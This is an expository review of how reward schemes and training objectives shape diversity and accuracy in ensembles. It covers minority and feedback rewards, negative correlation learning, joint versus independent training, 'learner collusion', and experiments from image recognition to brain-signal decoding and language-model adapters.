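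The market-like reward does surprisingly badly, given that it pays less for following the crowd. In the simulation, about 90 per cent of the factors ended up with essentially no attention. A rough calculation from the model's definitions shows why. The most important of the 10,000 factors agrees with the outcome about 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a worthless factor, so watching the best factor pays about 1.4 per cent more than watching a worthless one before any crowding. Crowding does little to reduce this advantage because the factors point in random directions. Roughly half of the agents therefore vote each way in every round, however they are spread across the factors, and the prize always splits into about the same number of parts. Putting 1 per cent of all agents on one factor raises the average share of agents who vote the same way as them from 50 to 50.5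 per cent, which cuts their pay by only about 1 per cent.

The most important factor therefore remains a better choice than an unwatched, worthless one until 1.4 per cent of all agents are watching it, about 70 times its ideal share of 0.02 per cent. Each of the next few hundred factors can attract nearly as many agents, which leaves none for the weaker factors. The same approximation predicts that, at equilibrium, all the agents watch the top 12 per cent of factors and the group is right about 67 per cent of the time, close to the simulation results.

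This result weakens the case for fitness sharing in ensembles that rely on many weak predictors. The discount for duplication depends on how many members are right in total, and in a large, varied population that number hardly changes when a few more members use the same clue. With only a handful of members, as in the table above, one copy halves the reward. In Mann and Helbing's simulations, market-like rewards did better than equal attention only when there were very few factors.

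Mann and Helbing also infer from the good performance of equal attention that too much diversity does less harm than too little, but in their model practically every factor carries some information. If nine in ten factors had no bearing on the outcome, the same kind of calculation shows that equal attention would be right only about 59 per cent of the time. Members of a real ensemble may well have learned patterns that are pure noise.

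### Why rewarding accurate minorities works

Minority rewards go to an agent only when it is right and most of the others are wrong, so only when the group is wrong. Suppose that three factors have importances of 3, 2 and 2. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the outcome always matches the majority of the factors. If 60 per cent of the agents watch the first factor and 20 per cent watch each of the others, the group follows the first factor. It is wrong in the quarter of rounds when the second and third factors agree against the first. In those rounds the agents watching the second and third factors are a correct minority and receive a reward, while agents watching the first factor never receive one. Agents therefore leave the first factor until fewer than half of them watch it. The group is then always right, and no agent receives a reward.

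The same logic works with thousands of factors. When the group is wrong, the factors that point to the right answer have too few agents for their importance, and the agents on those factors get the reward. Unlike 1/z, this scheme gives no reward in rounds when the group was right anyway. Mann and Helbing prove that the ideal division of attention is an equilibrium, and that the population returns to it after a small shift of agents between two factors. For disturbances across many factors at once, their proof covers only those that spread widely enough, and they rely on the simulations for the rest.

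However, their agents cannot misreport. Each one votes the way its factor points, and the reward affects only which factor it watches. A forecaster who could choose her vote would do best to vote against the expected majority, even if she were 95 per cent sure it was right, because voting with it could never earn her anything. Minority rewards are therefore unsuitable for eliciting members' beliefs, though they may be a good way to decide which factors members should watch.

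Paying people for their own accuracy is a human counterpart of flat rewards. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) paid people in a group estimation task either for their own accuracy or for the group's. Seeing other people's answers made the group less accurate, and the harm depended on how people were paid. Those paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average. They copied answers, whereas Mann and Helbing's agents copy each other's choice of information, but both kinds of copying reduce variety.

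### Paying members for moving the group towards the truth

A more direct approach is to reward each member for its effect on the group's error. Guocheng Wang, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin proposed such a reward in a 2025 article, *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*. Three of them set out the formula again in a follow-up, Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*. If a member predicts Y_A, the group predicts Ŷ and the truth is Y, the member receives

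Y_A × (Y − Ŷ).

They call this feedback. In the earlier example, with predictions of 3 and 7 and a target of 6, the average is too low by 1, so the members receive rewards of 3 and 7. The member with the higher prediction earns more, and when others imitate it, the average rises, as it does under joint training.

Each member in this model watches one factor and reports a multiple of it, and members revise both choices by imitating others. Rewarding members for their own accuracy, −(Y_A − Y)², leads the population to watch only the most predictive factor, much as flat rewards do in Mann and Helbing's model. Feedback keeps several factors in use, and the group eventually performs a linear regression although each member sees only one factor.

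For yes-or-no votes, feedback and minority rewards are nearly the same. If each vote is written as +1 or −1, feedback gives every member zero when the group is right. When the group is wrong, feedback gives 2 to the members who were right, necessarily a minority, and −2 to the others. The difference in reward between any two members is always four times the difference under minority rewards, and only these differences matter to imitators.

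Feedback can make the aggregate forecast exactly right while making every member's own forecast worse. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent factors, each with mean zero and variance 1, and half of the members observe each factor. A member's honest forecast is the value of the factor it observes, with an expected squared error of 1. The honest forecasts average to half the true sum, with an expected squared error of 0.5. As long as the average undershoots, members that report larger multiples of their factor earn more. If everyone reports double their factor, the average is exactly right, but each member's expected squared error rises from 1 to 2. Payments stop once the multiples average 2 within each half, so some members could equally well report five times their factor and others its negative. One member's forecast would then be useless to anyone who didn't know its multiple.

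The follow-up covers outcomes that do not depend on the factors in a simple additive way. In one of its test problems with two factors, the outcome is positive if both are above their thresholds or both are below. A single vote among members that each respond to one factor can't represent this pattern under any reward. Two layers of voting, in which members vote within groups and the groups then vote, can represent it. Yet with feedback, even two layers did no better than chance in Wang and colleagues' simulations, because feedback also rewards and penalises members of groups whose verdict was already certain.

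One solution, marginal feedback, pays a member only if removing its opinion or adding a second copy of it would change its group's verdict. Under this rule, a population of about 10,000 in 101 groups reached 92 to 97 per cent accuracy on four two-factor problems. On a threshold problem of this type, an intermediate number of groups worked best. With a single group, the whole population takes one vote, while groups of two contain too few different strategies for imitation to find good ones.

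Harder problems needed more layers. With six factors, the best accuracy was 57 per cent for two layers, 87 for three and 90 for four. Each layer also adds a condition that a member must meet before it is rewarded, so rewards become rarer and learning slows. Wang and colleagues describe marginal feedback as an estimate, from sampled outcomes, of the gradient that backpropagation computes exactly when neural networks train. An ensemble of networks doesn't have to rely on rare pivotal votes, because differentiating the loss of the aggregate forecast gives every member this gradient directly.

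## Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning trains each network in an ensemble on a mixture of its own error and the error of the ensemble's average. Liu and Yao presented it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999) as a way to train all the networks at once, so that they specialise and cooperate. EENCL took its correlation penalty from this method and added fitness sharing to select networks.

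Negative correlation learning is named for errors that tend to go in opposite directions, with one member too high when another is too low. In the earlier example of five members whose errors each have variance 10, a covariance of −1 would lower the expected squared error of the average from 2 to 1.2.

### The penalty and the training signal

Let member i predict f_i, let f̄ be the average of all M predictions and let y be the target. Each member minimises

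½(f_i − y)² + λ(f_i − f̄) × Σ_{j≠i}(f_j − f̄),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty multiplies the member's deviation from the average by the sum of the other members' deviations, so it looks like a charge for straying in the same direction as the others. But all the deviations together sum to zero, so the others' add up to −(f_i − f̄) and the penalty is simply −λ(f_i − f̄)². It is never positive. In effect, each member earns a bonus for being far from the average, whether or not that takes it closer to the target.

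An earlier method, published by Rosen in 1996, measured deviations from the target instead. It trained the networks one after another and penalised each new one for erring in the same direction as its predecessors.

To get the training signal, Liu and Yao differentiate the loss with respect to f_i while treating f̄ as a constant. The result is (f_i − y) − λ(f_i − f̄), which rearranges to

(1 − λ)(f_i − y) + λ(f̄ − y).

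At λ = 0 each member responds only to its own error, and at λ = 1 it responds only to the ensemble's error. For predictions of 3 and 7 and a target of 6, the members' own errors are −3 and +1, and the ensemble's mean prediction of 5 has an error of −1. Training moves each prediction in the opposite direction to its error signal. The last column assumes that each prediction moves by a tenth of that signal.

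| λ | Push on the member at 3 | Push on the member at 7 | Predictions after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up 3 | down 1 | 3.3 and 6.9 |
| 0.5 | up 2 | none | 3.2 and 7.0 |
| 1 | up 1 | up 1 | 3.1 and 7.1 |

At λ = 1, training moves both members by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 4. If training continues until the average reaches 6, the members end up at 4 and 8, each wrong by 2. For any λ between 0.5 and 1, the member at 7 also starts by moving away from the right answer.

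In all three rows, the average prediction after the step is 5.1. The members' signals average f̄ − y whatever λ is, so if networks could adjust their prediction for each example separately, λ would make no difference to the ensemble. It matters because a network has to use the same weights for every example. A small network can't fit all the examples by itself, and λ determines whether the other networks can make up for its errors.

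### The link to the ambiguity decomposition

Liu and Yao introduced the penalty as a heuristic. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, showed that it follows from the ambiguity decomposition. One can put a weight on the spread term in that identity and train the ensemble on

average of (f_i − y)² − λ × average of (f_i − f̄)².

Up to a constant factor, this has the same gradient as Liu and Yao's method. Substituting the decomposition back in gives another form of the same loss:

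(f̄ − y)² + (1 − λ) × spread.

This form makes the name "negative correlation learning" look a little misleading, because for λ between 0 and 1 the penalty encourages diversity only in comparison with independent training. The method never rewards disagreement more than the ensemble's own loss does. Independent training (λ = 0) adds the whole spread to that loss, joint training (λ = 1) adds none of it, and intermediate values add part of it.

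Brown and colleagues also show why a larger spread can fail to help. The expected spread and the members' expected average loss share a term, made up of the members' average variance and the differences between their typical predictions. An increase in this term raises both quantities equally, so it cancels out.

### How strong the penalty can be

Two versions of the strength parameter are in use, because f̄ is not really a constant: it moves when f_i does. Brown and colleagues call Liu and Yao's assumption incorrect, and write γ for the strength when the derivative takes this movement into account. The penalty's contribution is then −2γ(1 − 1/M)(f_i − f̄), so

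λ = 2γ(1 − 1/M).

With two members, λ and γ are equal, but with twelve, γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.92. For a twelve-member ensemble, a reported strength of 0.5 could therefore mean an even blend of the two signals if it refers to λ, or nearly full joint training if it refers to γ.

Brown and colleagues derive an upper limit on λ from the curvature of the loss as one member's prediction changes and the others stay fixed. This curvature is proportional to 1 − λ(1 − 1/M). If it is zero or negative, the loss has no minimum, so λ must be below M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two members and 1.11 for ten. In terms of γ, the upper limit is M²/(2(M − 1)²), which is 2 for two members and 0.62 for ten.

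This bound is too high for small ensembles, because it is derived by moving only one member at a time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative, and in their experiments λ = 1 was a useful practical limit. Reeve and Brown cite a later proof that the weights diverge for any λ above 1. The second form of the loss shows that two members can then keep lowering the loss by moving apart, without improving their average. With λ = 1.5 and a target of 6, predictions of 3 and 7 have a loss of 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and predictions of 1 and 9 have a loss of 1 − 0.5 × 16 = −7, although both pairs average 5.

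### What happens to a single member's forecast

Even below the limit, the penalty pulls members away from their honest forecasts. Suppose that a member's honest forecast is q and the other members' average is r. Its expected training signal is zero when it predicts

q + (q − r) × k/(1 − k), where k = λ(1 − 1/M).

Negative correlation learning therefore makes a member exaggerate its disagreement with the others. In an ensemble of ten, a member that has learned a 60 per cent chance of rain, while the others forecast 50 per cent, would report 68 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 86 per cent at λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.9 the formula gives a report above 100 per cent. At λ = 1 it reproduces the ideal report of 180 heads in Peker's coin experiment, as 45 + 9 × 15, where 45 is the honest forecast and 15 is its distance from the other nine members' forecast.

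This assumes that the others stay where they are. When all the members adjust, the cost can be modest. Take the earlier example of an outcome that is the sum of two factors, now with one member observing each. Minimising the blended loss gives these expected squared errors:

| λ | Multiple of its factor that each member reports | Each member's error | Ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
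| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5, the ensemble's error falls by more than half, while each member's rises by only 11 per cent. Raising λ from 0.8 to 1 removes the ensemble's small remaining error but makes the members much worse. However, the example favours the penalty because the outcome contains no noise and each member uses the exact relationship between its factors and the outcome.

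### Diversity as extra flexibility

Fitting noisy training data more closely does not always improve a model. Reeve and Brown analyse this through the ensemble's effective degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a fitted model follows its training targets. When one target changes slightly and the model is refitted, the prediction for that example moves at some rate relative to the change. The degrees of freedom are the sum of these rates over all the examples. A model that predicts the mean of N targets for every example has one degree of freedom, since each prediction moves by 1/N of the change, while a model that memorises all N targets has N. In ordinary linear regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters.

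Stein showed that if the targets contain Gaussian noise with variance σ², the expected error against the noiseless truth at the training inputs is the expected training error plus σ²(2d/N − 1), where d is the number of degrees of freedom. An additional degree of freedom therefore reduces this error only if it lowers the expected training error by more than 2σ²/N.

Reeve and Brown prove their results for members with fixed internal features, so that training sets only the weights on those features. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the training error never rises and the degrees of freedom never fall. The formula for d is simple if different members' features are uncorrelated on the training data. With M members that have H features each, it reduces to

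d = MH / (M(1 − λ) + λ).

For 100 members with ten features each, this gives 10 degrees of freedom at λ = 0, about 20 at 0.5, 92 at 0.9, 503 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 1. Most of the increase comes when λ is very close to 1. Independent training (λ = 0) leaves the ensemble no more flexible than one of its members, however many it has. If all the members have the same features, d stays at 10 for every λ and the penalty has no effect.

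On this account, the penalty should help most when each member is too simple for the task, the members have different features, and there is enough clean data to support a more flexible model. It should help little when the members are already flexible enough, and can do harm when the data are scarce or noisy.

Reeve and Brown also prove that λ = 1 is never the best setting in their model if there is any noise, because moving slightly below 1 always reduces the effect of noise by more than it raises the training error. The theorem doesn't determine how far below 1 the best value is. On robot-arm movement data, test error seemed lowest at λ = 1 until a finer search found a minimum at about 1 − 10⁻¹², which in practice is full joint training.

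The method is also closely related to weight decay, or Tikhonov regularisation, which discourages large weights. After a rescaling of the features, the ensemble's prediction multiplied by λ is the same function that one large model would learn with weight decay of strength (1 − λ)/(M²λ). When the members have fixed features, a single model with all the features and a suitable amount of weight decay can therefore provide nearly the same benefits as a well-chosen λ, without separate predictors that disagree.

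Ortega and colleagues object that training losses with an explicit diversity term, including Liu and Yao's, have no theoretical connection to the ensemble's error on new data. Reeve and Brown's analysis provides part of that connection for squared loss and fixed features. For deep networks, Reeve and Brown have only measurements. They trained ensembles of 30 small networks with three to five layers, then retrained them on slightly altered targets to estimate the degrees of freedom. As λ increased, the estimates rose and the training error fell, as in the fixed-feature model.

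### Experiments on predicting numbers

The early experiments were small. *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999) tested the method on the Mackey-Glass series, a hard-to-predict artificial time series, and on the assessment of Australian credit-card applications. It reported good generalisation on both, measured for the ensemble rather than for its individual members. According to Brown and colleagues, Liu and Yao had already observed in 1997 that a positive λ could reduce the covariance between networks, but too high a value quickly increased their variance and the overall error.

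Brown and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison on three datasets: Boston house prices, Friedman's artificial function with added noise, and LogP, a chemical property of 6,912 compounds. They ran 150 trials for each setting and chose the penalty strength on separate validation data. The gains over independent training were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the individual networks became more complex. On LogP, the penalty let six networks with two hidden units each match six networks with twelve, as the degrees-of-freedom account predicts.

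In a separate LogP test with twelve networks of six hidden units, the penalty lowered the mean squared error from 0.769 to 0.587. The best γ was 0.5, or λ ≈ 0.92. On the same split of the data, an earlier study obtained 0.601 with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, and 0.658 with a hierarchical mixture of experts. Negative correlation learning also beat bagging and boosting on Friedman's data, but did significantly worse than both on the Boston data. (Boosting trains members in sequence and concentrates on examples that earlier members got wrong.) With five larger networks of 50 hidden units each, the penalty changed the Boston error only from 0.0319 to 0.0313, which is within the margin of error.

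Brown and colleagues recommend starting with at least ten networks, each with two to five hidden units, and γ = 0.5. For ten networks that means λ = 0.9, so most of a typical member's training signal comes from the ensemble's error.

The best strength varies considerably between datasets. Reeve and Brown tuned λ on 20 datasets, using 100 members with ten random features each. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of training, gave an average λ of 0.99 on seven datasets and less than 0.5 on four. The ensembles predicted those four poorly, with errors between 0.69 and 1.05, where 1 is roughly the error of always predicting the mean. The error was at most 0.41 on the seven datasets with an average λ of 0.99. It makes sense that extra flexibility helped less where there was little to learn or a lot of noise.

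Bai, Tian and colleagues (2021) instead used the penalty to select and weight regression models that had already been trained, which leaves the members' predictions unchanged.

### Classification

Early classification versions kept the squared error and coded the correct class as 1 and the others as 0. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, adapted the idea to the log loss. They measure how far each member's probability for the correct class, p, is from the members' average probability for that class, p̄, by

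p/p̄ − 1 − ln(p/p̄).

This is zero when p = p̄ and positive otherwise. Averaged over the members, it equals the diversity under the log loss for an ensemble that averages probabilities. The loss is meant to discourage members from being close to p̄, and λ again sets the strength. Only the probability of the correct class counts, so two members that give it the same probability have no diversity, even if one gives the rest to "dog" and the other to "lorry".

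Zhang and colleagues split the final features of one network into eight groups and train a classifier on each, instead of training eight full networks. With ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, accuracy rose from 94.80 to 95.05 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 77.39 to 79.05 per cent. The best competing ensemble method reached 94.89 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 78.56 per cent on CIFAR-100. With the larger ResNet-101, their method beat the best competitor by 0.12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-100.

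The margins are small, and a comparison with other methods doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of splitting the model into eight classifiers. The comparison also measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the individual classifiers' probabilities remained reliable.

### Language models

A recent test on language models found no benefit. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles of small language models on simple stories and evaluated them on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses much of the same vocabulary but covers very different topics. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so there are several ways to define disagreement. Yunis tried three:

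- the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over all the tokens;
- the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities;
- the difference between the probabilities given to the correct token only.

Yunis trained the models one after another, partly because of the evidence that joint training can collapse in deep networks. Each new model got a bonus for differing from the average of its own prediction and that of one randomly chosen earlier model. The table gives the average log loss on Wikipedia for each version at its best settings.

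| Ensemble | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Different random starts, no penalty | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Squared difference | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Correct token only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |

Yunis reports no significant difference between any of the three and the ensemble without a penalty. This may be because a model that predicts a distribution over thousands of tokens can look different in many ways without learning anything new, for example by moving probability between unlikely tokens. Yunis tried the correct-token version for this reason, but it helped little, if at all. The bonus also encourages a model to disagree with the earlier model even when the earlier model was right.

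The result is weaker evidence against Liu and Yao's method than it may seem. Their networks train together, so each can respond to changes in the others. Yunis kept earlier models fixed while training each new one, which is closer to Rosen's procedure. The evaluation text was also very hard to predict. A log loss of 7.68 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the correct token, so all of these ensembles were predicting badly, and the evaluation would not show a benefit on text closer to the training stories.

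## Training all members on the loss of their average

In several experiments with negative correlation learning, mostly on small networks, the best setting trained each network almost entirely on the ensemble's error. Many modern networks can fit the training data on their own, and for them full joint training usually does worse on new data than independent training. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and two papers from late 2026 reopened the argument.

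### Mixing independent and joint training

Jeffares and colleagues study the problem with an objective that blends the two methods:

(1 − β) × members' average loss + β × loss of the aggregate forecast.

Members train independently when β is 0 and jointly when β is 1. The objective equals the members' average loss minus β times their diversity. Under squared loss, β has the same effect as λ in negative correlation learning, but the objective also works for other losses.

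As with λ, setting β above 1 leaves the objective without a minimum. The members' average loss then has a negative weight, so a member can lower the objective by getting worse, as long as the others limit the aggregate loss. Suppose that β is 1.1, that the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and that one of two members gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9. The average probability is then at least 0.45, so the aggregate log loss is at most 0.80, whatever the other member predicts. The other member's own loss has no upper limit, and the objective falls to about −0.13 when that loss reaches 20 and to about −4.1 when it reaches 100. Jeffares and colleagues prove that this happens with any loss that can grow without limit.

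As β increases from 0 to 1, most of its effect occurs near 1. Under squared loss, the objective is equivalent to training each member alone towards a target that shifts to offset the ensemble's error. If the average is too low by some amount, the target is above the true value by α times that amount, where β = 1 − 1/(1 + α)². For example, if two members predict 3 and 7 and the true value is 6, their average is too low by 1. Both members then train towards 7 at β = 0.75 and towards 15 at β = 0.99. The target returns to 6 as the average improves.

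### The comparison on ImageNet

Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight kinds of network from scratch on the ImageNet photographs. They averaged the members' probabilities and judged both training methods by the accuracy of that average. Five of the eight results are:

| Members | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18s | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 ResNet-34s | 73.11% | 68.91% |
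| 3 DenseNets | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 10 small ShuffleNets | 61.00% | 53.41% |
| 5 SqueezeNets | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Independent training did better than joint training with all eight kinds, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Joint training also gave the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whether the ensemble averaged probabilities or logits. Performance usually suffered only as β approached 1. For ensembles of simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, an intermediate value of β gave the lowest test loss, so some shared credit can help even where full joint training fails.

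### Tests for learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues blame learner collusion. Suppose several members would all make the same prediction, but training adds a different offset to each. If the offsets sum to zero, the members look diverse but their average stays the same. "Collusion" is a metaphor, since the members do not communicate and the offsets arise from ordinary gradient steps.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for such offsets by training ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular regression datasets, covering chemicals, weather, Facebook posts and abalone. They increased β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment ten times. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply near 1. There it was often well above the ensemble's squared error, meaning that the members' predictions were much further from their average than that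 average was from the true values.

Constant offsets accounted for much of this diversity. Jeffares and colleagues calculated how far each member's predictions were above or below the ensemble's on average, then subtracted that amount from each of the member's predictions. These corrections sum to zero across the members, so the ensemble's predictions stay the same. At β = 1, the corrections typically removed about half of the diversity.

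Jointly trained members also did badly when some of them were missing. Jeffares and colleagues removed a random 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members at test time. Near β = 1 this raised the ensemble's error sharply, while at lower values it made little difference. Offsets would explain this, because removing one member leaves another's offset uncancelled. If two members predict 1 and 9, their average is 5, but either one alone is 4 away from it. (It also means that a member's own output may be a poor forecast.)

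These experiments are good evidence that offsets exist, but weaker evidence that they harm the ensemble's predictions. A constant offset that cancels on the training examples also cancels on new ones, so the half of the diversity that could be subtracted has no direct effect on the full ensemble's predictions. Any direct harm must come from offsets that vary with the input, because these can cancel on the training examples without cancelling elsewhere. On the Facebook data, diversity became excessive near β = 1, but the ensemble's test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature carried almost all the useful information in that dataset.

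Their evidence of harm comes from image-classification ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 passes through the data. They tracked the gap between the aggregate's test loss and its training loss. The gap levelled off under independent training but became much larger under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles' training loss fell more slowly, and their test loss was higher even once their training loss was low. Diversity on the training data rose early, before the members' individual losses began to fall.

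Jeffares and colleagues left out a random subset of members at each training step to try to stop members from relying on particular others to cancel their offsets. Diversity fell, but each member trained on less data and became less accurate, which removed the benefit.

### How the size of the members matters

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) had found earlier, in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, that joint training can work very well if the members are small enough. They used the same blend of objectives but averaged logits instead of probabilities. They trained several ensembles, each with about 815,000 parameters in total, to recognise items of clothing in small pictures. A single network with 1,024 hidden units had an error rate of 10.2 per cent. When they divided the parameters among 256 networks with four hidden units each, the error rate was 16.3 per cent with independent training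 and 10.3 per cent at β = 0.95. Full joint training did almost as well.

A network with four hidden units is too simple for this task, but joint training lets 256 such networks work as parts of one larger network. The advantage of joint training disappeared as Webb and colleagues used fewer, larger networks.

With much more capable networks, the result reversed. Webb and colleagues trained ensembles of DenseNets, a strong image-recognition design at the time, on CIFAR-100. These are the test error rates:

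| β | 16 small DenseNets | 8 medium DenseNets | 4 large DenseNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

A further experiment with 16 plain convolutional networks covered the middle of the range. As each member grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters, the best β moved steadily away from 1. However, the best β does not depend on parameter count alone. The small DenseNets had about 100,000 parameters each and did best at β = 0.5, while even the largest plain networks did best between the extremes. The best β seems to depend on whether a member can fit the training data without help, which agrees with Reeve and Brown's account of diversity as extra flexibility.

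Webb and colleagues also cleared up a conflict in the literature. Another group had reported excellent results from two ways of training an ensemble jointly, but Webb and colleagues showed that both were mathematically equivalent to training the members independently, apart from the step size.

Webb and colleagues noticed that one member dominated when joint training failed. In the DenseNet ensembles at β = 1, one member performed well while all the others performed badly, even on the training data. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the data always dominated at the end. The ensembles of very small networks did not show this effect.

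When an ensemble averages logits, one sufficiently confident member can determine the aggregate forecast by itself, because a logit can be arbitrarily large. Once the aggregate fits an example, the shared error is close to zero and the other members have little left to learn from that example. Such an ensemble gains little from having several members. This pattern differs from one in which members have similar predictions and opposite offsets, although Jeffares and colleagues interpret dominance by one member as a symptom of collusion.

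At β = 0.99, just below full joint training, the 256 tiny networks were as accurate as at β = 1. They also kept that accuracy when more than half of them were removed, whereas at β = 1 accuracy dropped quickly as members were removed.

### A success with brain recordings

*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, October 2026) reported a clear success for a form of joint training in decoding speech from brain activity. The work used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The signal is so noisy that researchers usually combine many recordings of the same word or speech sound.

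Özdogan and colleagues ran each recording in a group through the same network, averaged the resulting logits and trained the network on the loss of that average. The alternatives were to average the raw signals first, or to train on single recordings and average the predicted probabilities afterwards. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally.

| Task | Signals averaged first | Trained singly, probabilities averaged | Trained on averaged logits |
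|---|---|---|---|
| 39 speech sounds, groups of 100 | 56.5% | 11.3% | 64.1% |
| 39 speech sounds, groups of 10 | 17.6% | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| 10 common words, groups of 10 | 54.4% | 40.0% | 56.4% |
| 10 imagined digits, groups of 10 | 43.2% | 52.6% | 41.8% |

Training on averaged logits did best in six of seven settings. The exception was the imagined digits, which had only 10,000 training recordings, compared with as many as a million for the other tasks.

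If each recording counts as a member, this is joint training, and Özdogan and colleagues argue that its success casts doubt on the collusion explanation. They also object to the explanation's logic because, by the definition of diversity, opposite shifts that leave the aggregate's loss unchanged must raise the members' average loss by as much as they raise diversity, even on the training data.

This objection is correct but incomplete. At β = 1, offsets that cancel do not change the loss, so Jeffares and colleagues are wrong if they mean that joint training gives members an incentive to inflate diversity. A derivation in their appendix shows that any set of offsets with the right average is equally good.

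However, offsets can appear without an incentive. Networks start with random differences, and the random steps of training can add more. Under squared loss with a target of 6, predictions of 3 and 7 have an objective of 1.4 at β = 0.9, and predictions of 1 and 9 have an objective of 2.6, so training pulls the members together. At β = 1 both pairs have the same objective, so this pull disappears. Collusion might be better described as joint training failing to restrain the members' differences, which would also explain why diversity rises so suddenly near β = 1.

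The success with brain recordings is also weaker evidence against collusion than it looks, because all the "members" are the same network. Separate networks can learn offsetting errors, with one predicting 2 too high on every input and another 2 too low, but any constant offset in a shared network applies to every recording in the group and so does not cancel. Sharing a network also prevents one member from dominating while the others remain untrained.

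The recordings also contain different noise, so each adds some independent evidence. Suppose that two words are equally common and that each of ten recordings independently favours the first by 60 to 40. Together they justify a probability of about 98 per cent for the first word, but if the network gives 60 per cent for each recording, averaging the logits also gives 60 per cent. For the average to be right, the network has to give 98 per cent for each recording, which requires logits ten times as large. This roughly matches the measurements, in which the gap between a recording's highest logit and its average logit was about 5 to 12 times as large as in networks trained on single recordings.

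By contrast, members of an image-recognition ensemble that all see the same photograph have much less separate evidence to add up.

In the word-recognition task, training on averaged logits made individual forecasts worse. For single recordings, accuracy was 27 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary training, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.05. For groups of ten, the method was more accurate and better calibrated than ordinary training, with a gap of 0.16 compared with 0.27.

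Part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline. On speech sounds, the network trained on single recordings predicted only the four most common sounds for every group. Özdogan and colleagues attribute this to averaging probabilities, which makes it hard for a rare sound to overtake a common one. They did not test the obvious control of training on single recordings and averaging the logits afterwards, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from joint training and how much from averaging logits.

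### A failure on the training data

In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (November 2026), Lin, Frazier and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising the joint loss. They fine-tuned ensembles of eight language models on multiple-choice questions. The members shared one frozen model and differed only in small trainable additions called adapters. Each ensemble averaged its members' probabilities.

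The table shows the results for one base model, Qwen3-4B, after three passes through 170,300 training examples. (Lin and colleagues number β in the opposite direction, so their 0.1 appears here as 0.9.)

| β | Aggregate's training loss | Members' average training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint) | 0.261 | 4.366 |
| 0.99 | 0.157 | 0.384 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
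| 0 (independent) | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Joint training had the worst result on the quantity it was trying to minimise. This can't be overfitting, because an overfitted ensemble would do well on the training data. Much better solutions existed, and joint training did not find them. (The higher losses at β = 0.7 came from one member that fitted the data poorly.)

Lin and colleagues explain the failure in terms of each member's responsibility, which is its share of the total probability that the members gave to the correct answer. When an ensemble averages probabilities and trains on the log loss, responsibility determines how strongly each example affects each member. Suppose two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The aggregate forecast of 0.5 is poor, and the second member needs a large correction. But its responsibility is only 0.001, so the training signal on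 its logit is also about 0.001, compared with about 0.5 under independent training. Lin and colleagues call this problem responsibility starvation.

Blending in some of the members' own losses fixes this. With M members, each member's weight on an example becomes β times its responsibility plus (1 − β)/M, so it never falls below (1 − β)/M. At β = 0.9, the second member's signal rises to about 0.05, fifty times its previous strength.

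The trained members largely fit this account. With another base model, Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight jointly trained members gave the same answer letter to every question in HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages. Every member had a worse log loss on that test than uniform guessing, even though their average predicted well. Under joint training, increasing the number of members from 8 to 16 raised the loss on new questions from 0.61 to 0.96. At β = 0.9, the same change lowered the loss from 0.43 to 0.39.

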